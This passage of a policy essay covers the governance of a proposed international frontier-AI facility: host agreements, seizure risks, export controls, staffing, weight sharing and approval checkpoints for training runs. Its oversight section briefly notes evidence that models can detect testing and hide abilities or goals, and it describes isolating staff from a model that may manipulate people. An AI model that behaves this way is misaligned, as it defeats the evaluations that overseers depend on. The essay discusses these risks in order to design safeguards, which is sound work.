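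France can impose a remedy if ITER breaks the safety rules and the two cannot agree on one by a set deadline. In an emergency, France can order ITER to suspend operations, without waiting for talks if the danger is serious and imminent.

The French regulator, ASN, has used its authority over ITER. Perrier (2022), in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, reports that in January 2022 ASN refused to let ITER begin the next stage of assembling its reactor, which ITER had expected to start on 1 February. ASN (2022) cited unresolved design questions and technical problems on the construction site. ITER's immunities did not prevent a national regulator from blocking this work, even though the project's seven members include some of the world's most powerful states.

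The two host agreements differ most on security and on who can stop the work:

| | CERN in Switzerland | ITER in France |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by officials | Only with consent | Consent presumed for agreed inspections and emergencies |
| Safety rules | CERN's own, certified by its hosts | French law |
| Stopping the work | Host may request it for security reasons | Host may order it for safety reasons |
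| General security exception | Yes | No |
| Disputes | Three-member tribunal | Talks, then arbitration |
| Withdrawal by the host | Two years' notice if talks on revision fail | Euratom, the host party, may not withdraw |

The ITER treaty is the better starting point for AI. France, the host, has wide powers, but the treaty limits them to listed subjects and gives France no general right to act on national security grounds. France may halt the work but may not confiscate the equipment. An AI treaty could similarly let the host's safety regulator stop a training run without letting anyone copy the weights.

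The founding treaty would also have to specify which AI rules apply, because ordinary law might leave a gap. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of the largest models but exempts models built solely for scientific research, and a joint laboratory might claim that exemption. Members could prevent this by accepting the host's rules in the treaty, following the example of Article 14 of the ITER Agreement. This was easier for ITER because nuclear safety already had an established body of law and an experienced regulator, and few possible hosts have anything comparable for frontier AI. A weak regulator might miss a real danger, while a government could use a strong one to delay decisions it disliked. To reduce the risk of such delays, the treaty could send any long suspension to an independent technical panel, with the facility remaining shut until the panel had ruled.

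Intelsat is little help on these questions because its main assets were satellites in orbit, which no government could physically seize. Forethought notes that members had the right to own and operate their own ground stations. A government could therefore disconnect its own station.

### What the AI proposals specify

Two of the most detailed plans, MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, name possible hosts, but neither describes what a host would have to promise.

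Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as the host but do not discuss how it would consent, whether its police could enter the facility, or what would happen if it changed its mind. They want researchers to sign secrecy agreements and face prison for breaking them, which would require a host agreement or something like it. An international organisation has no criminal courts, and its staff normally have immunity for their official work. Some country would therefore have to make leaking the facility's secrets a crime, and the organisation would have to waive immunity before that country could prosecute.

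MacAskill's draft treaty, which Forethought published, gives the organisation ownership of the models but has no terms on entry, seizure, lawsuits or disputes with the host. It also leaves out the shared kill switches and divided weights, although these are the proposal's main protection against an American takeover. The plan is unfinished, but these omissions would matter a great deal to the smaller founders.

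American law makes the gap more serious. The other six ITER members signed a separate agreement on its privileges and immunities, but the United States did not. Instead, it protected ITER through a 1945 statute that lets the President grant an organisation immunities by executive order and later limit or withdraw them. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* that this statute gives organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, and people can sue foreign governments in American courts over their commercial activities. Selling access to AI models would clearly be a commercial activity. A treaty could provide stronger protection, but American courts follow a later act of Congress if it conflicts with an earlier treaty.

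MacAskill's plan to hire existing companies as developers would give the host state another way to gain access to the models. ITER's immunities cover the organisation and its staff, but according to Grammatico-Vidal, its contractors' employees remain under ordinary French law. If an American company trained the models, the US government might not need to enter the facility, because it could give orders to the company, whose engineers would already have access. To prevent this, the treaty would have to extend some protection to the contractor, or the international organisation would have to employ the people who handle the weights.

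Other plans deal with parts of the problem. The Joint Undertaking that CFG favours would normally share the EU's own immunities, including protection of its premises from search and confiscation. These immunities would cover a site inside the EU, but a site in Britain, Switzerland or Canada would need a separate agreement. Bostrom's plan is more explicit than most about what the host must not do, but its promises protect a company's shareholders. Goldstein and Salib do not choose a location, so their plan does not bind a particular host.

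Chatham House argues that CERN's immunities help insulate it from political pressure. They do protect it from taxes, lawsuits and routine interference, but they have never been tested over something its host badly wanted.

### If the host wants the models

A host could cut off the electricity, send in police or soldiers, or keep the models for itself. A treaty is more useful against some of these dangers than others.

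Cutting the power is the least serious action the host could take against the facility. It would stop a training run, delay the members' work and cost them money, but it would not give the host the model. ITER's founding agreement requires Europe, as host, to provide connections for 120 megawatts of continuous power and up to 500 megawatts in short bursts, and enough cooling water to remove an average of 450 megawatts of heat. A similar promise would protect an AI facility against neglect or a petty dispute. The facility could also generate some of its own electricity, though the fuel would still have to cross the host's territory. Members might want the host to be able to cut the power, since it is a crude way to stop a dangerous model.

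It is harder to prevent the host from entering the facility. The facility could have its own guards, but no government is likely to accept a foreign force on its soil that could hold off its army. The host could also put pressure on its own citizens who work there. CERN and Switzerland have agreed to draw up a short list of Swiss staff who are exempt from military duties. If the army mobilised, CERN could only ask for others to be excused. No essential system at an AI facility should depend entirely on people the host could call up.

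Once inside, the host could copy a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, in about 27 minutes. That is the time needed to transfer two terabytes over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection. ITER's process for settling disputes is much slower. If members cannot settle a dispute in consultation, either side can ask for mediation, which can take up to 90 days and ends in a recommendation. Binding arbitration follows only if both sides agree. This process is reasonable for a dispute over who pays for a component, but an AI facility's members would learn the result long after the host had started using the model.

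A host state may ignore even a clear court ruling against it. After militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages and return the building. Iran did not comply. It freed the hostages in January 1981 as part of a deal in which the United States released billions of dollars in frozen Iranian assets.

A treaty for an AI facility could give the other members leverage over the host by providing that a host that seized the site would lose its shares, its access to computing in other countries and its supply of parts for the chips. These penalties should take effect automatically, because members might hesitate to vote to punish a powerful ally. The treaty should also contain no broad security exception, so that the host would know exactly which act would trigger the penalties and could not easily present a takeover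 as a routine precaution.

These penalties can deter a host only while it still expects to need the other members. If a government believed that the model would give it a decisive military or economic advantage, it would care little about losing its shares. The United States is the most likely host to take this view, because it would own more compute than all its partners combined and could replace much of what they withheld. A small host such as Singapore would have far more to lose, but a larger power might press it to let that power into the facility.

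Technical safeguards such as shutdown switches and weights divided among the members could deny the host a working model, but would leave it with the chips. If MacAskill's project could train a model in three months using all its compute, the American half could in principle train a similar one in about six, as long as enough of the engineers cooperated. Adding chips from American companies would shorten that time. Even safeguards that worked perfectly might therefore give the other members only a few months, though that time would still be valuable if they had agreed how to use it.

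A host could also acquire the models without breaking any rule if the treaty's terms for ending the project are carelessly drafted. When ITER finishes, it must hand its facilities to France for dismantling, along with a fund to pay for the work, and France remains bound to use them only for peaceful purposes. If CERN dissolved, its convention would make the country where it has its seat responsible for winding it up, unless the members agreed otherwise. These rules are sensible for old machines that other members don't want, but in an AI facility they could leave the host with the chips and every copy of the weights. The treaty should therefore require members to divide or destroy the weights before the host takes over the buildings.

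### Consent from the country that licenses the chips

The host's agreement is not enough if the chips come from American companies. Rules that the US Commerce Department issued in October 2023 require a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries. They also require one to send these chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. The rules can apply to chips made in Taiwan, because manufacturers there use American technology.

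US export rules for chips were written for countries and companies, so it is unclear how they would apply to an international facility. If China were one of several owners of an organisation based in Geneva, it would not be obvious whether the organisation counted as Swiss, Chinese or neither. The founders would need an answer from the US government before ordering any chips, and it would have to cover replacements and later generations as well as the first delivery.

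The US government could also change its answer. In April 2025 it began to require a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. By July it had told Nvidia it would grant the licences. In January 2026 it agreed to consider applications for the more powerful H200 case by case. This shift happened to favour the buyer, but it shows how little a facility with a ten-year plan could rely on current policy.

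Membership might secure the chips if the United States took part. Forethought's draft treaty would give member countries the right to buy frontier chips. Under the ITER agreement, by contrast, no member has to transfer equipment or technology if its own export laws forbid it. That clause probably made it easier for the United States to join a project with China and Russia. A similar clause for an AI facility would let the United States refuse to supply the next generation of chips and still remain a member in good standing.

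An export licence could also conflict with the host agreement. The US Commerce Department sometimes sends officials to check that a buyer is using exported equipment as promised. If the host agreement barred anyone from entering the facility without the Director-General's consent, these officials would need consent too. The facility might lose its licence if it refused them, but admitting them would give one country a right of inspection that other members might lack. The simplest solution would be for the United States to accept inspections by the organisation's own multinational staff. If it insisted on sending its own officials, the other members should at least have the right to accompany them.

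### Data embassies

In a data embassy, one country keeps data or computing equipment in another, and the host agrees not to interfere with it. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement in 2017. Estonia keeps backup copies of important government records in a Luxembourg data centre so that the state can keep functioning after a cyberattack or an invasion. Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter its part of the building, as they would at an ordinary embassy.

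Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025. The draft describes three arrangements:

- A foreign government could have a data centre for its own use, with privileges similar to those of an embassy.
- A company could run a data centre under the law of a foreign country that had made an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
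- A provider could store customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign country, with Saudi courts helping to carry out that country's court orders.

Under the draft, customers who distrust Saudi law could still use Saudi land and electricity. They would still face American chip controls, since exporting advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia has also required a licence.

A data embassy is quicker to arrange than an international organisation because only two governments have to agree. For the same reason, it creates no joint supervision. Estonia alone controls its data in Luxembourg, and under the Saudi draft each data centre or customer would be subject to one foreign legal system. If the United States placed a training cluster in a Saudi data embassy, US allies would have no more say over the models than if the cluster were in Texas.

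Each member of a joint project could still use an agreement like Estonia's to keep its share of the computing, or an encrypted backup of the weights, in another member's territory. Then a host that seized the main site could not deprive the others of the model. But each additional complete copy would give thieves another target, so the backups would be safer if no single location held all the weights or the means to decrypt them.

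## Who could work there and see the results

A physicist at CERN can discuss results with anyone, publish them, and leave for another laboratory at any time. At MAGIC, the single facility that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, a researcher could go to prison for leaking secrets and could not work on similar AI projects elsewhere after leaving. A frontier AI facility would have to combine the two approaches, because its researchers would be used to working openly and its models would be worth stealing.

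### Publication and peaceful use

CERN may not do military work and must publish its results, and each rule makes the other easier to follow. Outsiders can see from the publications that the laboratory is not working on weapons, and the laboratory has no military secrets that would stop it from publishing. Member states may withhold their own information if they think sharing it would harm their security, but CERN has no similar right to withhold its results from them.

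The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory in Dubna, Russia, declares that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes", according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025). This rule limits what anyone does with the results, whereas CERN's limits what its staff work on. An AI facility could turn down every military project and still train a model that helps an army choose targets. It would therefore need a rule like JINR's, though nobody could enforce that rule once the model's weights were public.

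ITER's rules come closer to what an AI facility would need. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires members to use whatever the project produces only for peaceful purposes. ITER must publish its scientific results after a reasonable delay that gives inventors time to protect their work. This suits patents, which protect an invention even after it is published. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets, which lose their value once published.

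Even safety research can be risky to publish. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method for getting the same capability from a smaller "black box", a model whose inner workings nobody understands. Inside MAGIC this would improve safety, but outsiders could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from its own member countries.

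Under CFG's plan for a European institution, staff would share information unless there was a clear security reason not to, and concealing information without such a reason could end a programme. CFG would also protect whistleblowers and tell the public what the institution's models can do, including models still in training. This openness is attractive while the models are fairly harmless, but as they become more dangerous, the security exceptions would probably cover most of the work that outsiders want to see.

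### What strict security would cost

MAGIC's security rules include compartments, background checks, monitoring of scientists' "lifestyle", secrecy agreements and limits on later employment. Compartments limit each scientist to what their own job requires, so that a spy can steal only part of the project, but they probably harm research more than the other rules do. The cause of a failure in testing may lie in training data that the testers may not be allowed to see, and reviewers can't find flaws in work they aren't allowed to read. At Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion among the scientists for this reason, although the general in charge wanted strict compartments.

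Hausenloy and colleagues cite the same bomb project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, as evidence that secrets can be kept. The project was kept secret from the public but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. Britain had vetted Fuchs, and the Americans had relied on that vetting. A joint AI facility would have this weakness with every member, because each government knows most about its own citizens and the others would have to trust its checks.

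Background checks are meant to keep out spies and people a foreign government could blackmail. But an American top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, and a company could hire the candidate in that time. The checks could also exclude many of the best people. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. A facility that rejected anyone with family or friends in China would lose a large share of the field, and a facility that had China as a member could not apply such a rule.

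Lifestyle monitoring continues after hiring and can cover a scientist's finances, mental health and personal contacts. It is meant to detect when a reliable employee falls into debt or comes under pressure. Intelligence agencies monitor staff who have few comparable employers to choose from, but an AI researcher who objects can join a company that is much less intrusive. Monitoring could also reveal which employees were complaining to member governments, so the monitors would need supervision too.

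The threat of prison for breaking the secrecy agreement is meant to deter deliberate leaks. But the agreement could also leave a young scientist with five years of work that they cannot show to their next employer, and it might silence someone who believed that a model was dangerous. The founding treaty should therefore guarantee staff a legal way to warn the member governments, which the MAGIC proposal does not provide.

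Non-compete clauses prevent people from taking the facility's methods to a rival. They may be the hardest rule to justify at MAGIC, because its members would already have banned frontier training everywhere else, leaving few rivals to join. The clauses would still seriously hurt staff, most of whom have no other profession. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some British employees for up to a year not to work for a competitor. A joint facility could do the same, but a year's pay would not make up for a long ban on working for competitors.

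Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralising and suppressing safety research could slow it down. An approach that would slow research less would be to let very few people copy the weights and apply the strictest rules only to those people. This would protect the finished model fairly well, but it would protect the methods less, because many more people have to know them.

### Employees, visitors and contractors

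CERN employs about 2,700 staff, mostly to build and run its machines. The Moscow Times (2024) puts the wider community at around 17,000 researchers, most of whom work from their own institutes. Those institutes pay them, so CERN gets far more research done than it could afford to pay for itself. This arrangement would suit an AI facility that offered shared computing or let outsiders test models, but not one that kept its weights secret, since thousands of visitors would need access to the systems they were studying.

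ITER has direct employees and staff on loan from its members. It appoints people on their qualifications but also tries to distribute posts in line with each member's contribution, and no appointment can exceed five years. Staff on loan bring expertise home, which is part of what members pay for. At an AI facility, they could also bring home the methods for a competing national project. Both ITER and CERN forbid staff to take instructions from any government, but compliance is difficult to verify when someone's next job depends on a ministry at home.

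Intelsat bought its satellites from companies. According to Forethought's history, firms competed for the contracts, and members received work in proportion to their investment only if price and quality were competitive. Intelsat could therefore use the best manufacturers without recruiting their engineers.

MacAskill proposes the same arrangement for AGI, with a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as the contractor. The project would start with an experienced team, and parliaments would not have to approve the salaries directly. However, an AI model is soon out of date, whereas a customer can operate a satellite without knowing how to build the next one. If the contract ended, the members would own the model, but the people who knew how to improve it would still work for the company.

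Forethought's draft treaty does not mention methods that the contractor already owned, so the contractor might be able to stop anyone else from developing the project's models further. ITER has a partial solution. According to ITER's *Intellectual property*, contractors must declare the intellectual property they bring with them, and the contract must deal with access to it. But the ITER agreement covers trade secrets only if they are documented, and much of what an AI team knows, such as which training runs failed and why, may never be documented.

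Under CFG's proposal, programme directors would fund open research at universities, institutes and companies. In-house teams would do the work that needs secrecy or long collaboration, such as training large models.

Each programme would begin with a three-month trial, during which its director would refine the plan with a panel of independent experts. The leadership would then decide whether to fund it and which of two security levels it needed. Programmes would run for five to seven years. CFG would accept that as few as one in ten might succeed, provided the successes were important enough, and would reserve at least a quarter of computing and staff spending for basic research. "Systems engineers" would follow all the programmes and connect researchers with one another and with possible users. The institution's five directors could not add another layer of management without the member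 states' permission.

This is the most promising of the staffing plans, because most researchers could keep publishing while a smaller group accepted strict rules. Its main weakness is that the leadership would choose the security level before anyone knew what a programme would discover. A university team could find a dangerous method and tell colleagues about it before the next review. The partners would have to agree in advance that the facility could move a programme to the higher level at short notice. A timescale of five to seven years also suits basic research better than frontier training, where a plan can be out of date within a year.

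### Would the best researchers come?

Abecassis and colleagues argue that bridge powers could "call home" many leading researchers by offering good salaries, enough computing power and a project that serves the public. As evidence, they cite a count that links 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers to countries other than the United States and China.

In October 2025, 87 of the 100 most-cited people who listed "machine learning" as a field on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, came from or worked in a country other than the United States or China. A Canadian at Google in California would count towards the 87, and so would an American at Oxford. Most of the 100 probably have ties to the United States as well, so the figure shows how international the field is but is weak evidence of who would move to a joint facility.

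Citations are also a poor guide to who can build a frontier model today. They accumulate over decades, which favours older academics, and many engineers at frontier companies publish little or nothing. Some of the 87 may come from countries that would not be members. A better test would be to ask people who have recently trained large models whether they would move, and on what terms.

AI company staff who moved to a joint facility would give up very high pay. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The next month, Bloomberg reported that Meta had hired one Apple engineer for more than $200 million over several years. Very few people get such offers, but the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock compensation in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee.

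A joint facility could afford a small team at that price. CFG expects data centres to take about €25 billion of the €30–35 billion it budgets for the first three years, which leaves €5–10 billion. Three hundred researchers at $1.5 million a year each would cost $1.35 billion over that period, or roughly €1.2 billion. The political problem is harder, because ministers would have to defend salaries several times their own.

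Public bodies' ordinary hiring rules would make this worse. CFG cites EuroHPC, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers and added only 21 people in 2023, reaching a staff of 36. EuroHPC blamed its small administration and the difficulty of finding specialists. CFG says its preferred legal form, the Joint Undertaking, would allow more competitive pay, but EuroHPC is also a Joint Undertaking and voluntarily adopted restrictive hiring conditions. The founding rules would therefore have to explicitly allow higher pay.

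Some evidence suggests that a public mission helps with recruitment. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind even though its advertised salaries went up to only about £145,000. But it needs far fewer people than a frontier developer, and they don't have to leave their field to join.

OpenAI's own history is probably a better guide. It began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and it persuaded Ilya Sutskever, one of the field's leading researchers, to leave Google. It still paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016, and he said he had turned down offers several times larger. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, partly to offer staff a stake in the company. Some people will therefore accept less pay for a good cause, but a joint facility would still have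 to pay them well, and the gap between such pay and what companies offer has grown since then.

Strict secrecy would also weaken the mission's appeal. Abecassis and colleagues think researchers would come partly because they dislike the leading companies' opacity, while MacAskill counts on them to accept tiring security rules. Each could be right about some researchers, but a facility as closed as MAGIC would lose many of those who came for the openness.

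### Withdrawing access from Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. Russia took part under a cooperation agreement rather than as a member. Such agreements normally last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' notice (CERN, 2023). In December 2023, CERN's Council decided to let its agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse in 2024. World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* reports that the Council also ended the separate agreements that let Russian institutes join individual experiments.

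CERN stopped issuing new passes to people from Russian and Belarusian institutions before it ended cooperation with Russia, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) reports that by the time cooperation ended on 30 November 2024, fewer than 350 scientists still had a Russian affiliation, and most of them did not live in Geneva. Those who lived there and had no other link to CERN lost their visas. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for another year, according to Physics Today.

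The rule applied to institutions, not nationality. A CERN spokesman told AFP that around 90 Russians had moved to laboratories elsewhere and could continue, The Moscow Times reported. CERN also kept its agreement with JINR, although JINR is near Moscow, because it is an international organisation. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* says that the March 2022 restrictions on JINR remain in place. Several hundred of the original 1,000 scientists were from JINR, so the break was less complete than that figure suggests.

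Russia is still a full member of ITER. The ITER agreement lets a party leave after ten years but has no procedure for expelling one, and any amendment to add one would need Russia's consent. Russia also supplies parts of the reactor. In November 2022, more than eight months after invading Ukraine, it shipped one of the giant ring-shaped magnets from St Petersburg. Without Russia, the other members would have had to find new suppliers for a project that was already late.

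Russia's legal position and the equipment it was making therefore explain much of the difference in outcomes. CERN can also expel a full member by a two-thirds vote if that member fails to meet its obligations. The founders of an AI facility should include a similar rule and avoid depending on any one member for parts that nobody else can supply.

An AI facility would need to cut off a hostile member much faster than CERN did. CERN ended cooperation with Russia two years and nine months after the invasion of Ukraine, and almost a year after the Council's final vote. The delay did little damage because CERN publishes its results. At an AI facility, a hostile member could use those months to copy models and question its staff when they return home. CFG would let members suspend a country's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology and finally expel it. The director should be able to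 cut off access immediately and ask the members to confirm the decision afterwards.

CERN's distinction between nationality and institution would also be harder to maintain at an AI facility. It treated individual Russians fairly, and a physicist who moved to a Swiss university posed little risk. But a government that badly wanted a model could threaten the relatives of a citizen who worked on it, no matter who employed that citizen.

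### Papers, access or weights

A member could receive the facility's research, permission to use its models, or the weights themselves. Research can help a member to build models of its own. Permission to use a model normally comes through an API, a connection that lets customers send requests to a model on the owner's computers. With the weights, a member can run and modify the model without asking anyone. The main proposals make different choices:

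| Proposal | Research | Use of the models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | Vetted before release, even to members | Members share the benefits of systems judged safe | No rule given |
| European plan, CFG | Open unless sensitive | Open at first, more restricted as risk rises | Public, then licensed firms, then CFG's institution only |
| Blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues | Shared regularly among members | Founders decide; licences assumed | Founders decide |
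| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | No rule given | Members and countries in good standing can buy access | Encrypted parts with founders; release is a major decision |
| US-China laboratory, Goldstein and Salib | Shared between both countries' researchers | Each country runs its own version | Both countries |

Under CFG's rule, access would narrow as the models became more dangerous. The institution would publish the weights of its early models so that small companies could build on them. Once that became too risky, it would license the weights to approved firms, which would pay towards its programmes and sell services to the public. It would keep the most dangerous models in-house and set up a product team to run them for customers. The sequence is sensible, but the middle stage could be the least secure, because a thief could steal the weights by breaking into any one of the approved firms.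 The institution would also have to tighten access just as the models became most valuable, when member states and paying companies would have the most reason to object.

Forethought's draft treaty guarantees members no better access to the models than non-members in good standing, who can buy API access to whatever the project chooses to release. A country such as Canada could help pay for AGI and still have no right to use the best version. If the treaty is supposed to attract allies, it should at least guarantee them access on the same terms as the United States.

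API access keeps the weights in one place but leaves customers dependent on whoever runs the model. That dependence would be acceptable to countries that mainly want to slow an AI race, but it would defeat the purpose of the Blueprint. The Blueprint suggests that licences and access could depend on how much money, computing power, data or staff each member contributes. It also argues that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold a model from everyone else.

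The strongest objection to sharing the weights is that each extra copy makes theft more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 2 percent chance of having them stolen in a year. With nine holders, the number of founders in MacAskill's plan, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent. With 25, the number of members CERN has, it is about 40 percent.

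Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data. Doing the same with a dangerous AI model would be reckless. Forethought suggests sharing some technologies widely while restricting those that favour attackers. But the same model may be useful for both defence and attack, so the members would often have to decide both who could have it and what they could use it for.

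A reasonable compromise would be for members to run the model in their own data centres on hardware that prevented them from copying the weights. They would depend less on the main site, and the organisation could still control who had the model. If the hardware's protections proved too easy to break, a group worried mainly about theft would have to settle for API access, while one that wanted independence would have to accept a greater risk of leaks.

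## How members would inspect the work and stop it

To have real control, members need their own people inside the facility and a rule about who may stop the work. That rule has to hold even when the host would rather ignore it. A member that uses the facility's models only through an API has to trust someone else's account of what they can do, and even a member with its own copy of the weights cannot tell from them what the facility plans to train next.

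### Who decides, and when

Members can check the work before and during a training run, when testers examine the finished model, and when the decision is made whether to release it. Most proposals are vague about at least one of these checks.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, sets out the clearest chain of decisions. It sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to global public safety. Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could build and run systems in the third tier. Nobody, including the laboratory, could build the most dangerous systems until safety methods improve.

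A scientific commission estimates how dangerous a type of system is. An agency, which also writes the licensing standards, recommends whether the laboratory should go ahead, and a political council decides. When experts disagree about a risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the decision to follow the most cautious reasonable estimate.

| Proposal | Before training | During training | Tests afterwards | Release |
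|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | Proof of safety at the current level; no judge named | Constant oversight; nobody named to abort | Safety check on outputs; no tester named | No decision-maker named |
| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | Simple majority, under an agreed safety policy | Founders' kill switches | Extensive tests; no tester named | Two-thirds of votes |
| Coalition, Brundage | Joint safety policy | Tests at each set increase in compute or ability | Experts from rival companies, outside scientists | Wider approval for higher stakes |
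| CIGI laboratory, Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Council, on the agency's advice | No inspector named | Commission assesses risk | Council sets priorities for use |

Approval before training matters because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. Someone may steal it, or its developers may use it for AI research before they understand it. ITER is already under a similar rule. The French nuclear regulator can stop it from beginning the next stage of assembly, as it did in 2022.

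Under MacAskill's draft treaty, starting a training run is not a major decision, so the United States could approve one alone. The run would have to follow a "responsible scaling policy", a written commitment about the tests and protections a developer needs before making a model more capable. This policy would need two-thirds of the votes, so the partners' influence over training would depend on how specific they could make it. The draft is stricter about members' own large training runs outside the project, which would need the organisation's permission and checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The draft contains no such check on the project's own models.

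The members would also have to agree on how much risk to accept. Brundage asks whether people would accept, for example, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability, and wants to put such questions to the public. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where the usual limit for severe damage to a reactor core is one chance in 10,000 per year. A laboratory that accepted that risk for each training run and did ten runs a year would face a total risk of about one in 1,000 per year. But nuclear engineers can calculate how often pumps and valves fail, while nobody has a comparable method for the chance that a new model will escape control. A numerical limit may therefore be less useful than a rule about who has to be convinced.

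Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes such a rule for a project run by the US government alone. The technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting, to a board of technical experts. A supermajority of the board would have to accept it at each of four kinds of checkpoint:

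- before the main training run starts
- after that run, before the later training that shapes the model's behaviour
- before staff use the model in their own work
- before the model gets access to further systems, data or computing power

A joint facility could adopt these checkpoints almost unchanged, with board members from several countries. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that developers may be able to train a very advanced model before anyone can make a watertight safety case for it, and concludes that pauses are likely. The problem is worse for MAGIC, which would not be allowed to move beyond existing capabilities until its models are provably safe. Nobody can prove this about a large model today, so MAGIC might stay at its first stage for many years, though its supporters might not mind.

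The facility needs a quick way to stop a run. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any employee, however junior, halt one, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line. The employee would go through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior staff and ultimately the board. A saboteur could misuse this system to delay a run, but only for about an hour.

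Tests of the finished model are not fully reliable. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when they are being tested, which could allow them to hide abilities or goals. Brundage would bring in experts from competing companies to look for each other's mistakes, and would let outside scientists study the models' inner workings on site or through specially designed APIs. Testers at a joint facility should also report directly to the members rather than to its director, because a director facing a deadline has reason to prefer favorable results.

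According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in June 2026 to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Members of a joint facility could ask for much more, including access during training and access to models the facility never releases.

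The treaty would also have to define deployment. MacAskill makes its timing a major decision, but his draft does not specify whether deployment includes use inside the project. If it does not, the contractor could use a new model to design its successor without asking the smaller founders. Brundage worries instead that a country with a secret project of its own might vote for delay at the joint one so that it can catch up. One of his remedies is to give some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no rival project to protect.

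### Lessons from high-containment biology laboratories

In their 2025 design for a joint laboratory, Cass-Beggs and colleagues draw on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories for both decision-making and daily procedures. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes high-containment laboratories as essential both to health security and to the governance of research with civilian and military uses. A joint AI laboratory would likewise serve both security and the governance of such research.

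An outside regulator can stop dangerous work at a laboratory even when the laboratory belongs to an army. In July 2019 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stop work on the most dangerous pathogens, partly because of problems with its system for decontaminating wastewater. The laboratory restarted some of the work that November and the rest the following spring. The CDC could easily enforce the order because it and the laboratory belonged to the same government.

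Smallpox is a closer match for a joint facility. By international agreement, only two laboratories keep the live virus, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one at Vector in Siberia. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects both about every two years, and a WHO committee must approve any research with the live virus. This arrangement has lasted for decades, even when relations between the United States and Russia were very bad. But WHO has no physical control over the stocks. In 1996 its member states set June 1999 as the date for destroying them, then postponed it, and both laboratories have kept theirs.

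The comparison is weakest on timing. A biologist usually knows roughly how dangerous a pathogen is before working with it and can choose containment to match, but an AI developer learns what a model can do only by training it. A joint AI laboratory would therefore have to start each large training run with protections strict enough for the worst plausible result and relax them afterwards, which would make ordinary research slower and more expensive. An inspection every two years would also be far too infrequent, since the facility might train several generations of models between visits.

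### Splitting the weights among the founders

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing so that any six of the nine founders could together unlock the encrypted weights.

Suppose three countries want to keep the number 5 secret but let any two of them recover it together. They pick another number at random, say 3, and draw a line that starts at height 5 and rises by 3 with each step to the right. Country A receives the line's height after one step (8), B its height after two (11) and C its height after three (14). The countries then erase the 5 and the 3.

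If A and C later combine their numbers, they can calculate that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. They then subtract 3 from A's 8 to get the secret, 5. A cannot work out the secret alone, because a line through its point could start at 1 and rise by 7 per step, or start at 7 and rise by 1. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number instead of ordinary arithmetic, so every possible secret is exactly as likely after A sees its share as it was before.

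To require six of nine, the founders would use a curve instead of a line. They would choose five random numbers, a₁ to a₅, and calculate each share from

secret + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

with x = 1 for the first founder, 2 for the second and so on up to 9. Any six points fix the whole curve, including its starting height, while five reveal nothing about the secret.

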